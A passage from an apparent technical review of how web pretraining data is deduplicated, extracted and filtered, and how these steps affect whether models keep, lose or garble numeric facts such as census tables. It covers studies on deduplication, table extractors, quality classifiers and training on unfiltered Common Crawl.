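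Removing exact strings probably would not prevent this, because a model can memorise a template from copies that differ slightly. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, inserted ten copies each of artificial 100-token passages into books and continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on them. They measured how well a test based on the model's loss could tell these passages from unseen ones (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ten exact copies scored 0.90, ten copies with four tokens replaced in each scored 0.87, and a single copy scored 0.59. With four replacements spread evenly through the text, the copies would usually share no string of 50 tokens, so a filter like Lee and colleagues' would miss them. It would usually also miss copies of a template that has a different number every couple of dozen words.

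### Deduplicating across years of crawls

Common Crawl visits many pages repeatedly, so developers must decide whether to remove copies within each crawl or across all of them. For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first deduplicated across all 96 crawls, starting with the newest. This removed up to 90% of the oldest crawls and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on a sample of the remaining data did little better than models trained on data that hadn't been deduplicated.

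To find out why, they split a crawl from 2013 into the 31 billion tokens that had survived and the text the process had removed, which came to 171 billion tokens after deduplication within that crawl. A model trained on the removed text did better than one trained on the surviving text. Deduplicating each crawl separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models, so the team chose that method. The team later used the surviving text as the worse version of the 2013 crawl when setting its filter limits.

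Deduplication across crawls probably favours short-lived numbers over lasting ones. Suppose a census page and the short Halvorsen quote page both stay online through all 96 crawls and pass the other filters. Deduplication within each crawl leaves 96 copies of each. Deduplication across crawls leaves one census page but all 96 quote pages, because the changing prices make each of them look new. Penedo and colleagues did not count numbers, but this effect would fit their finding that the surviving text was worse.

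Later projects differ on whether to remove copies within each crawl or across crawls. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) followed FineWeb and removed copies only within each crawl, which still deleted 40% of the remaining pages on average. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes removing near-duplicates across 99 crawls, after which the developers deliberately repeated selected data. This lets them control how often the model trains on a page, provided the right version survived.

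### Old values beside new ones

Figures can stay in training data long after they go out of date. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. They call the date of the version a model predicts best its effective cutoff. The training data for the RedPajama models included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model they tested had an effective cutoff of around mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia articles in the RedPajama data were versions from before 2023, many of them collected by Common Crawl.

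Deduplication had missed many of these copies, some of which differed only in their citation numbers. In another case, deduplication moved the effective cutoff of the model's knowledge to an earlier date. The Pile, a dataset used to train the Pythia models, deliberately includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. The cutoff moved because deduplication removed the extra copies but left older versions from Common Crawl.

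These results concern whole articles, and a model that best predicts wording from 2019 could still give the latest population. But repeated copies of an old figure could also lead a model to give that figure instead. If four pages give Ostwick's 2011 count of 13,067 and one gives the 2021 count of 13,902, a model that reproduced those frequencies would answer 13,067 four times out of five. That answer would be outdated but not fabricated, since a census reported it.

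A model trained on both an old and a new census count may not learn to prefer the new one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models trained on contradictory answers to the same question tend to prefer the correct one, and suggests that unpredictable errors are harder for a model to accommodate than predictable ones. An old census count, however, is as predictable as a new one. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on false versions of facts, such as Paris as the capital of Germany, only partly overwrote the originals and made recall inconsistent. A model that has learned two census counts might likewise give one or the other depending on how the question is worded.

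One remedy is to keep the newest copy in each cluster, as the K2-V2 developers did among web pages. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the same choice, after which fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained. This works well when a site updates a figure at the same address and changes little else, but less well for copies on other sites, which can be older than their crawl dates suggest. Cheng and colleagues found that a page crawled in 2023 may contain a Wikipedia article from 2016.

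### Fewer templates, but fewer true figures

The best evidence on this trade-off comes from *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*, by Wang, Wang and colleagues at Tencent (2026). They replaced dates, prices and statistics with placeholders, much as CCNet does, then looked for repeated passages within pages. They trained models with 30 billion parameters on about 295 billion tokens each. Natural Questions and TriviaQA test factual knowledge, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

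| Training data | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplicate pages removed | 27.65 | 77.92 | 29.74 | 57.71 |
| Also keeping only one copy of each repeated passage | 24.32 | 77.36 | 34.42 | 60.23 |
| Also keeping more copies of rare or short passages | 28.14 | 78.89 | 33.51 | 59.43 |

Keeping only one copy lowered the Natural Questions score by 3.3 points but raised GSM8K by 4.7 and MMLU by 2.5. Keeping more copies of rare passages restored the lost knowledge and kept most of the gains. Each row appears to come from one training run, and TriviaQA barely changed in the second row, so the evidence that strict deduplication harms recall comes mainly from one test. The results also don't show whether any harm came from less repetition or from losing different values that had the same placeholder.

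The more generous rule depends on how often a passage occurs (C) and its length in characters (L). For passages under 512 characters, the number of copies to keep is

1 + (C × 0.97^(C−1) − 1) × (1 − L/512), rounded up.

For a 128-character passage, the rule keeps 3 copies out of 4 and 10 out of 33, but only 1 out of 1,000. This works well for cookie notices. But if a statistics office publishes 1,000 town pages with the same 128-character passage around different census counts, the placeholders make them look like 1,000 copies, and the rule keeps only one. The rule therefore removes a greater share of larger and more consistent databases.

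Losing exact repetitions of a figure may not matter much. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that models could use a fact more flexibly after training on varied restatements of it than after training repeatedly on the same sentence. Near-duplicate removal leaves most restatements in place, since they share few 5-grams. The advantage of restatements may shrink in larger models, though. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) found that documents with the same meaning act increasingly like exact duplicates as models become more capable.

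The loss of distinct figures is more serious. When one of 1,000 town pages survives, the other 999 counts disappear unless they also appear elsewhere. Some of those that appear elsewhere become singleton facts, which occur exactly once in the training data and are easier for a model to get wrong. However, removing the copies also means the model sees the template less often and is less likely to memorise it. None of these studies counted invented figures, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

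Giving the kept page more weight does not recover the figures on the deleted pages. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a Portuguese dataset, keeps one page per cluster and gives it more weight the larger the cluster was, with a cap for very large clusters because they tend to be spam or boilerplate. This restores some of the original frequency of an article copied 50 times, but if the cluster was 50 flats listed on one template, it only repeats one flat's price.

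A pipeline could separate these cases by comparing the numbers before deleting anything. If the numbers agree, one copy is usually enough. If they differ and the pages share a web address, the newer page should replace the older one. If they differ because the pages describe different towns, the pipeline could delete the shared wording and keep each town's name with its figures.

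## Extracting tables from web pages

Extraction comes before most filtering and deduplication. Later stages cannot restore a table that the extractor dropped, and any numbers it garbled may end up in the training data. *Beyond a Single Extractor*, by researchers at Apple, Stanford and the University of Washington, compares three extractors used for large open datasets: trafilatura (FineWeb), resiliparse (DCLM-Baseline) and jusText (Nemotron-CC).

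### One table in three styles

Suppose a page about Osmere County has one sentence of prose and a small census table. jusText splits the page into blocks and judges each by its length, its links and its share of very common words such as "the". Table rows have few such words, so jusText generally deletes the table:

```
Most towns in Osmere County grew between the last two censuses,
although a few in the north lost some of their residents.
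```

Trafilatura has more elaborate rules, meant to keep lists, tables and comments as well as prose. It writes tables in Markdown, a simple notation that puts vertical bars between cells:

```
Most towns in Osmere County grew between the last two censuses,
although a few in the north lost some of their residents.
| Municipality | 2011 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Ostwick | 13,067 | 13,902 |
| Carrow | 30,274 | 33,158 |
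```

Resiliparse relies on fast, simple rules about HTML tags. The documentation for Resiliparse's *HTML2Text* describes a main-content setting, which DCLM used, that removes menus, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. Resiliparse keeps the table but puts only white space between the cells:

```
Most towns in Osmere County grew between the last two censuses,
although a few in the north lost some of their residents.
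Municipality 2011 2021
Ostwick 13,067 13,902
Carrow 30,274 33,158
```

Real tables often come out worse. In one of the paper's examples, a fan site's table of Pokémon moves lists a move with a power of 80 and an accuracy of 90%, which resiliparse extracted as "08080" and "09090%". The site's code probably includes a hidden copy of each number, padded with zeros for sorting, which resiliparse joined to the visible one. An extractor can therefore add false figures that no web page displayed to the training data, though the paper does not estimate how often this happens. Trafilatura kept the same table's column headings but lost nearly all the rows.

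### Combining extractors

The researchers extracted the same crawled pages with each of the three tools and put every version through DCLM-Baseline's filters and deduplication. Of the pages that survived with at least one extractor, 61% survived with only one, so a dataset built with a single extractor misses many pages that its filters would have accepted with another extractor.

They then combined the three sets, keeping one version of each page, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 276 billion tokens. The percentages below are the share of pages that passed DCLM's quality classifier.

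| Extractors | Pages let through | Tokens available | Average of 22 general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 11% | 386 billion | 47.4 | 52.9 |
| All three | 11% | 565 billion | 47.9 | 51.4 |
| All three | 11% for resiliparse, 15% for the others | 662 billion | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Resiliparse | 18% | 650 billion | 47.1 | 47.4 |

Combining the extractors increased the number of tokens by 46% with equally strict limits and by 71% with the looser ones. A second round of deduplication reduced the larger gain to 58%. The general average barely changed, while the MMLU score fell by about two points, which may be noise. Letting more pages through with resiliparse alone gave about as many tokens but lowered the MMLU score by 5.5 points.

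The extra tokens matter most when data is scarce. In a test with 1-billion-parameter models and a quarter of the usual pages, the resiliparse data had to be repeated 15 times, and the model trained on it scored 30.8 on the general tests. The combined data was repeated about 9 times, and the model trained on it scored 33.5.

The pages added to the combined dataset may still lack their tables. If a page fails a filter because it contains many numbers, its jusText version can pass the same filter because jusText deleted the table.

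General benchmarks would not reveal the loss. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) applied the same filter rules to the output of four extractors, including these three. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the scores differed by at most 0.003 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect accuracy. The choice of extractor seems to matter more without filters. *FLUX* reports that trafilatura produced 137 billion tokens and resiliparse 279 billion from the same crawl files, but small models trained on the unfiltered text scored 43.3% with trafilatura and 40.9% with resiliparse. Much of the text resiliparse adds is probably noise that later filters remove.

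### How CC-Tables was built

*Beyond a Single Extractor* introduces CC-Tables, a set of Common Crawl pages selected for their tables, to study tables directly. To qualify, a table first had to have header cells, at least ten rows and three columns, and the same number of columns in every row. The nine-town census table used earlier would just pass, if its header counts as a row. The seven days of Halvorsen share prices would be too short, but a month of them would pass.

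Many useless tables remained, such as clothing size charts, forum landing pages and empty calendars. The researchers therefore trained a small classifier on the tables' HTML, labeling the examples by the web addresses they came from.

| Examples of useless tables | Examples of useful tables |
|---|---|
| Product lists from shops | English Wikipedia |
| Site metrics | Government websites |
| Forum listings | Addresses containing words such as "statistics" or "dataset" |
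| User profiles | Articles and software documentation |
| AccuWeather forecasts | T4, an existing collection of filtered tables |
| Google Patents listings | |

These labels reflect the kind of site and how much prose usually surrounds the table. They don't depend on how long the numbers stay true, although the two often go together. Weather forecasts count as useless, but share prices are not on the list, and one of the paper's example pages shows data for a mutual fund. The researchers also kept a whole page if any of its tables scored above 0.75, so several bad tables could be kept along with a good one.

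The selected pages came to 62 billion tokens with resiliparse, 59 billion with trafilatura and only 21 billion with jusText.

### Answering questions about tables

The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens each, 80% from DCLM-Baseline and 20% from CC-Tables. They tested the models on 100 questions from WikiTableQuestions, which asks about Wikipedia tables, with each table written in seven formats. The existing scoring code counted the brackets and quotation marks around an answer, so a wrong one-word answer could match four tokens out of five. They fixed this before scoring.

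A model trained without CC-Tables scored 1.1, even though it had twice as much training data. The table lists scores for runs with CC-Tables, including those with other mixes.

| Extractor for the table pages | 10% table pages | 20% table pages | 50% table pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resiliparse | 10.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Trafilatura | 2.2 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| jusText | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The table pages helped much more when they were extracted with resiliparse, and a 10% share gave most of the gain. Resiliparse did best in all seven test formats, including Markdown, which is trafilatura's own style. Using trafilatura for both the table pages and the rest of the data in a 50% mix still scored only 2.7, so a clash between the two parts does not explain trafilatura's low scores. The researchers could not rule out that trafilatura had simply lost more of the cells.

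With only 100 questions, a score near 12 has a standard error of about 3 points. Resiliparse's lead is large and appears in all three mixes, so it is probably real, but the difference between trafilatura and jusText could be chance. The researchers repeated only two of the 1-billion-parameter runs and none of the 7-billion-parameter runs. In the two they repeated, the average over the general tests varied by one or two points from run to run.

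### Adding tables at the end of training

The researchers also tried adding tables late in training. They took DCLM's own 7-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on more than 2 trillion tokens, and replaced the data in its final stage with the same 80/20 mix, using resiliparse for the tables. This raised its WikiTableQuestions score from 5.0 to 22.7. Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 29.3, so the new final stage closed 73% of the gap.

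The model became worse at other things, and the researchers reduced this cost by averaging weights. Each weight in the averaged model is

α × (weight after table training) + (1 − α) × (original weight),

so α = 1 is the table-trained model and α = 0 would be the original.

| Model | WikiTableQuestions | Average of 22 general tests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original DCLM model | 5.0 | 56.0 | 63.7 |
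| Table training, α = 1 | 22.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| Averaged, α = 0.85 | 22.4 | 55.7 | 62.7 |
| Averaged, α = 0.80 | 18.8 | 56.1 | 63.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29.3 | 56.5 | 66.2 |

At α = 0.85, the model kept nearly all of the improvement on tables and lost only 0.3 points on the general tests instead of 2.3. Its MMLU score was still a point lower than before. The researchers picked 0.85 after seeing these scores, so the scores are probably slightly inflated.

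The benchmark puts the table in the prompt, so it tests how well a model reads, not whether it can recall a figure or admit that it doesn't know one.

Researchers could test both using the models from the extractor comparison. The resiliparse and jusText versions trained on the same selection of pages, but most of the tables were present in one and absent from the other. Researchers could ask both models for figures from those tables without showing them the tables, then count wrong figures and refusals. This would come close to the missing experiment described at the start. The comparison would be imperfect because the jusText model needed about 28 billion tokens of table pages and only 21 billion were available, so some of the text must have been repeated during training.

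### Extractors that use a language model

A newer approach uses a small language model to identify the main text. *Dripper* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a 0.6-billion-parameter model to label each block of a page as "main" or "other". The software then copies the main blocks from the original HTML. Since the model writes only labels, it cannot change or invent a number. It normally treats a table as a single block, so it keeps or drops the whole table.

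*AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) uses this model in an extractor called MinerU-HTML, which writes simple tables in Markdown and leaves tables with merged cells as HTML. The table below compares it with the older extractors on human-annotated pages. The first score measures how well the extracted text matches the main content on pages with tables, and the second compares the rows and cells of each table with the correct ones. A perfect score is 1 on both.

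| Extractor | Text match | Table structure |
|---|---|---|
| Dripper / MinerU-HTML | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Trafilatura | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Resiliparse | 0.55 | 0.02 |
| jusText | 0.40 | not reported |

(The first column comes from *Dripper* and the second from *AICC*, which used a different version of the model.)

Resiliparse scores almost zero on structure because it does not mark the boundaries between cells, yet its output was the best training data in the experiment above. A high structure score is therefore weak evidence that a model will learn more from the tables.

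The marking instructions excluded automatically generated details such as timestamps and view counts. An extractor that follows them would drop the follower count from the Halvorsen page but might well keep the share prices as the page's main content.

Ma and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 62 billion tokens of text extracted by either MinerU-HTML or trafilatura. The models averaged 50.8% on 13 general tests with MinerU-HTML and 49.7% with trafilatura, but none of the tests was about tables. Both datasets had also been filtered with Gopher's rules, which can delete number-heavy pages however well the extractor handled them. Markdown may make deletion more likely, because every vertical bar counts as a word without a letter if the filter splits text at spaces. The Markdown row for Ostwick would then need 23 words of prose elsewhere on the page to satisfy the 80% letter rule,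 compared with 7 for the row with plain spaces.

Running the model on every page would take too much compute, so Ma and colleagues group pages that share a template. They run the model on one page per group, turn its decisions into fixed rules, and apply those rules to the rest of the group. Only 0.4% of pages need the model. But one mistake affects the whole group. If the model wrongly drops the population box from one town's page, the rules could drop it for every town on the site.

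An outside test, *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), is less favourable to MinerU-HTML. It compared 13 extractors on 1,497 recent pages. On product-grid pages, MinerU-HTML scored 0.51 for matching the correct text and resiliparse scored 0.59, while on single-product pages the two were nearly equal. Foley also checked for short phrases that an extractor should or should not keep. Resiliparse kept 74.5% of the wanted phrases and 22.8% of the boilerplate, while trafilatura kept 69.5% and 6.6%. The scores ignore word order, so they do not show whether tables stayed intact.

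The ReScraper model from Yu and colleagues combines extraction and cleaning. It receives all the visible text of a page with numbered lines and lists the lines to remove. It then either keeps the remaining text, cuts more of it, deletes the page or rewrites it. A 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on the resulting text scored 0.318 on general tests, compared with 0.307 for the best alternative. Leaving out the rewritten pages lowered a 1.4-billion-parameter model's score from 0.273 to 0.252, so rewriting contributed to the gains. But rewriting carries the same risk of altered figures as in Nemotron-CC, because it is the only one of these operations in which the model composes new text.

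*SCRIBES* (2025) avoids this risk by having a language model write a script that extracts facts from HTML tables and infoboxes as triples, such as "Ostwick, population in 2021, 13,902". Adding the triples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about web pages by more than 4%. This result, too, measures how well a model reads its prompt, but the format could also suit pretraining because each number stays next to its town and year even if a later filter removes the surrounding lines.

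## Filtered against unfiltered web text as models grow

A table that survives extraction, heuristic filtering and deduplication can still be lost when a quality classifier scores the whole page. With the computing power developers use today, dropping low-scoring pages raises benchmark scores. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* finds that this benefit shrinks and then becomes a disadvantage when a large enough model trains for long enough on a fixed supply of text. In that case, developers could keep every census table and ticker on the web. But the experiments mostly measured how well models predict prose, so the conclusion may not hold for numbers.

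### How page-level classifiers score text

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Hugging Face used Llama 3 70B, a large model from Meta, to rate sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. It then trained a model with 110 million parameters to predict those ratings, because running the large model on every page would cost too much. Pages that score below 3 are usually removed. The small model processes at most 512 tokens at a time, so whether a long table further down a page is kept may well depend on the page's opening.

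The DCLM classifier is simpler. It uses only words and pairs of words, and gives higher scores to pages that resemble a reference set. Most of that set is conversations with GPT-4, and the rest comes from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

Wettig and colleagues compared both classifiers on their 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl. They selected 29 billion tokens either at random or by taking the highest-scoring pages, and trained a 1-billion-parameter model on each selection. Perplexity in the table is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.

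| Selection | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average of nine tests | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30.3 | 57.5 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 34.3 | 56.0 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| DCLM | 33.4 | 59.0 | 55.1 | 14.0 |

Both classifiers improved the average test score but made the model worse at predicting held-out text. One would expect this if the classifiers moved the training data away from ordinary web pages, and both did increase the share of knowledge articles, tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums.

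Wettig and colleagues also picked pages at random while matching the proportions of topics and formats that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers had each produced. That alone gave 84% of FineWeb-Edu's average gain and 35% of DCLM's. A developer could therefore get much of FineWeb-Edu's benefit by setting the proportions directly, and could choose a larger share for tables. FineWeb-Edu's classifier slightly favors structured data, but this is weak evidence that it keeps tables, because that category also includes glossaries, dictionaries and film databases.

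Filtering also helps in somewhat larger runs. In *TBDFiltering*, Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. They grouped similar pages, had a language model rate a few from each group using FineWeb-Edu's instructions, and kept the highest-rated groups. Models trained on the selected pages did better on eight common benchmarks than models trained on a random sample.

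However, the scores depend partly on style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving the information. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing the cut-off to passing it (the abstract gives 7%). The model may have added or lost some content, but the effect appeared in all 26 subject areas they tested. A page of share prices would thus probably score higher with an encyclopedic introduction, although the prices would be no more useful.

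### Why classifier filtering helps

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, shows that a classifier works only partly in the way developers often assume, by finding web pages similar to its reference set.

Suppose a classifier is trained to distinguish reference pages from ordinary web pages, using equal numbers of each. If it learns perfectly, its score for a page is r/(r + 1), where r is how common that kind of page is in the reference set divided by how common it is on the web. Say news makes up 20% of both, while tutorials make up 10% of the reference set and 2% of the web. News is twice as common as tutorials in the reference set, but its ratio is 1, so it scores 0.5. Tutorials have a ratio of 5 and score 0.83. A page's score therefore depends on how rare its kind is on the web as well as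 how common it is in the reference set.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web dataset. Stricter selection generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But with most reference sets, the loss on the reference set fell and then rose as selection became stricter, and in two cases the strictest selection gave a higher loss than no selection. The loss rose on the reference pages that most resembled ordinary web text, but kept falling on those that least resembled it.

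This can make a filtered dataset better than its own reference set. In one test, Nait Saada and colleagues built a reference set large enough to train on directly, and a model trained on it reached 50.1% accuracy. They then used that set as the reference for another round of filtering, and a model trained on the top 1% of the web pages reached 53.8%. They conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad text, and that a high score mostly means a page suits the benchmarks.

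Bare quote pages are common on the web and presumably very rare in chat transcripts, so their ratio is close to zero and a classifier like DCLM's should reject them. Census tables are rare in both, so their score depends on a handful of training examples and could easily differ between two classifiers built the same way.

### Filter rankings at different scales

A filter that helps a small model may not help a large one. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2026), Ardalani, Kang and colleagues introduced QualityPajama, a collection of 23 versions of Common Crawl text that differ in how they were filtered, deduplicated or rewritten. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted a curve of this form for each version:

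loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

Most filters improved some parts of the formula and worsened others. One step removed placeholder text, pages containing code, and pages with an unusual proportion of letters and digits. It cut A from 6,415 to 3,212, which lowers the loss, but it also cut α from 0.44 to 0.39 and raised E from 0.16 to 0.50, both of which raise the loss. The curves for different filters often crossed, so the best filter depended on model size, the amount of data and the compute available. Ardalani and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves instead of relying on one small experiment.

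The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Exact deduplication removed only 17% of the text, yet according to the fitted curves it cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 100. The fit for that dataset puts E at 0.05, which would mean an ideal model could give the correct next token an average probability of about 95%. No model could do that on text with many names, prices and free choices of wording. The curves probably fit the models Ardalani and colleagues trained much better than they predict far larger ones.

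### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* tests the most extreme option, which is to remove nothing. Three researchers at Stanford took a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool, a 240-trillion-token collection of Common Crawl text. Because resiliparse had extracted the text, the sample should still contain most of its tables. They made five filtered versions:

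| Filter | Tokens kept | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| Stop words: page must contain common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition: page must not repeat itself too much | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English: a classifier must recognise the language | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb: the three filters above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

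They trained models of several sizes on each version for up to 100 billion tokens, repeating the text as needed, and compared the lowest loss the models could reach with each version. They averaged the loss over three other datasets: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu, and Cosmopedia, which was written by a language model.

Whether filtering helped depended on the size of the model. At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text did worse than those trained on the four larger filtered versions and showed no sign of catching up. At 330 million parameters or more, they eventually beat models trained on any of the five filtered versions. Larger models reached this point sooner. The 1-billion-parameter model overtook the best RefinedWeb result after about one pass through the unfiltered text and reached the lowest loss of all, 3.37.

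Unfiltered text wins with a large enough model partly because the filtered versions run out of text. A run of 10 billion tokens goes through the unfiltered sample 15 times but through the DCLM-Baseline version about 710 times. To test this explanation, the researchers increased DCLM-Baseline to 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and the unfiltered text still won with a large enough model. But the experiment only tests what to do when good text is scarce. The researchers expect filtering to remain important for developers who have more filtered text than they have the computing power to train on.

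### The stop-word filter

Of the five filters, the stop-word rule comes closest to removing pages that contain no prose. It is the common-word test that rejected the Halvorsen quote page and accepted the Osmere census page. Large models did better without it, which might suggest that pages of bare numbers are harmless or even useful.

The shares in the table suggest a different explanation. Only 28.2% of the tokens passed the English filter, and almost any English prose of reasonable length contains a couple of stop words, so most of the half that the stop-word rule removed must have been in other languages. The result mainly shows that large models can learn something from foreign-language pages, or at least ignore them. Pages of numbers were probably a small part of the removed text, and they could have helped or hurt the models without changing the outcome.

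Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026) developed a similar but more flexible rule in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*. It looks up how common each token of a page is in the whole dataset, then drops pages where the average or spread of these frequencies is far from the median. Many of the removed pages were lists of nouns with few function words such as "the" and "is". Models trained on the remaining text had a higher average score over 20 benchmarks than models trained on text filtered by the other methods tested. Filtering 6 billion tokens took a quarter of an hour, compared with 216 GPU hours for a method that runs a language model on every page. A bare table would probably stand out in the same way as a list of nouns, but the benchmarks do not show whether removing such tables affected the models' factual knowledge.

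A clearer test would first restrict the sample to English and then apply the stop-word rule. The English classifier would also need checking, since it might reject a page of numbers for having too few words to identify the language.

### The projection to 10³⁰ operations

To find out when unfiltered text would win at full scale, the Stanford researchers repeated the comparison with RefinedWeb on samples of up to 10 billion tokens. With a 1-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it won on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

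The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × training tokens. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the crossing point therefore rose about 150-fold, from about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations on the smallest sample to 6 × 10²⁰ on the largest, which had 15 times as much text. Larger models need fewer passes, so the researchers estimated the crossing point under two assumptions about how developers would scale up. One fixed the number of training tokens per parameter at 600, and the other fixed the number of passes at four. Both estimates for all 240 trillion tokens were near 10³⁰ operations.

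That is about 2,000 times the paper's estimate for the largest models so far, 5 × 10²⁶. The paper also cites a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030. Both assumptions give the same total but imply different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on about 42 passes through the text. With four passes, the model would have about 170 trillion parameters.

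The projection extends a trend measured on at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. It also covers only one filter, RefinedWeb, and ignores duplicates, which are more common in all of Common Crawl than in a small sample. A new filter that discarded less of the useful text could move the crossing point further away. For at least the next few years, the practical question is which filter to use, and the experiments on noise are more informative about that choice than the projection is.

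### Noise on its own pages

To see how much useless text a model can absorb, the researchers added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. The first was random sequences of words from a set of 10,000 made-up ones, such as "htb hqovl bdwws". The second was additional web pages with their words shuffled.

Random strings and shuffled pages both raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model. Random strings did less harm to larger models, and a small amount even helped slightly. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the original sample except the largest, which had eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. The paper suggests that shuffled pages still show which words belong together, so a model that sees "France" and "Paris" on the same page can learn that they are connected.

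This would help much less with figures. If we shuffle the Osmere page, the nine town names still appear with the 27 census counts, but nothing connects Ostwick with 13,902. A model could learn roughly how large such towns are, which would lower its loss on similar pages and help it produce believable counts, but it would be unable to produce the right count for a given town.

Models can tolerate so much junk because they can distinguish it from normal text. After a few made-up words, a model can detect a random string and adjust its predictions, while its predictions for normal text stay the same. This has limits, since the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a page, where nothing yet indicates whether the page is shuffled.

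Ru and colleagues give a similar mathematical argument. They generated noise as random integers, but each integer stood for a token in the model's vocabulary, so the noise was garbled text rather than figures. They prove that a small enough share of noise does not change the best predictions for clean text, assuming that no passage could occur in both the noise and the clean text. In their experiments with GPT-2-sized models, 5% noise raised the loss by only 0.2%, and the models trained with noise predicted text from arXiv and Wikipedia slightly better than the model trained without it.

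The results also show that choosing a dataset by loss alone can favour the one with the worse classification score. The model trained on noise from a narrow band of tokens predicted clean text better than the one trained on the same amount of fully random noise, but it did worse at text classification with a linear classifier.

### Noise inside ordinary text

Noise does more damage when it appears in the middle of normal sentences. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Liu and Jin (2026) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on web text, replacing some of the target tokens with random ones. They trained the noisy models for longer to keep the amount of correct text the same. With half of the targets replaced, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

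This increase means that the average probability of the correct token fell by half, though Liu and Jin call it modest. The probability fell because a model can't predict which targets will be random, so it minimizes its loss by halving the probability of every sensible continuation and spreading the other half over the whole vocabulary. Halving a probability adds log 2, or 0.69, to the loss, which accounts for nearly all of the 0.72 increase. The model seems to have learned the language almost as well as before, and also that half of its targets were unpredictable.

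Only some numeric boilerplate is easy to distinguish from other text. The first two lines of the Halvorsen quote page make clear what it is, so a large model can probably treat it as a separate kind of text. But a product description that ends "now only £41.87" looks like any other prose up to the price. Likewise, the words before the number in "Population: 13,902" on a town's page are the same whether the count is current, outdated or wrong.

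Noise can also make training fail. In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) added random tokens to clean text and trained models with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, using 20 random seeds for each setting. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run on clean text diverged.

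Zhang and colleagues found that noise limited to a few different tokens caused far more failures than noise drawn from the full vocabulary, which Ru and colleagues had used. It made little difference whether those few tokens were common or rare. Noise inserted between the original tokens was worse than noise that replaced them, and models with more layers were especially vulnerable. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 3 of 20 runs at only 5% noise.

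Zhang and colleagues mention hash codes, strings of digits and letters that identify files, as a natural example of noise with a small vocabulary. Long runs of digits would be another, at least for models that split numbers into single digits. But their experiment scattered individual tokens through normal text, while the digits on a ticker page appear together and are surrounded by labels, so tickers may be much less disruptive.

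The instability is also easy to fix. QK-layernorm, which rescales the values a model uses to decide how much attention to give each earlier token, prevented every failure, even with 70% noise. Cleaning the data still gave the lowest loss, so the noise remained harmful. Instability is a reason to check the model's design before deleting numeric pages. It has no direct connection with invented figures. A developer would notice a diverged run and restart it, but the loss curve can be smooth for a model that invents census counts.

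### Does the no-filter result hold for figures?

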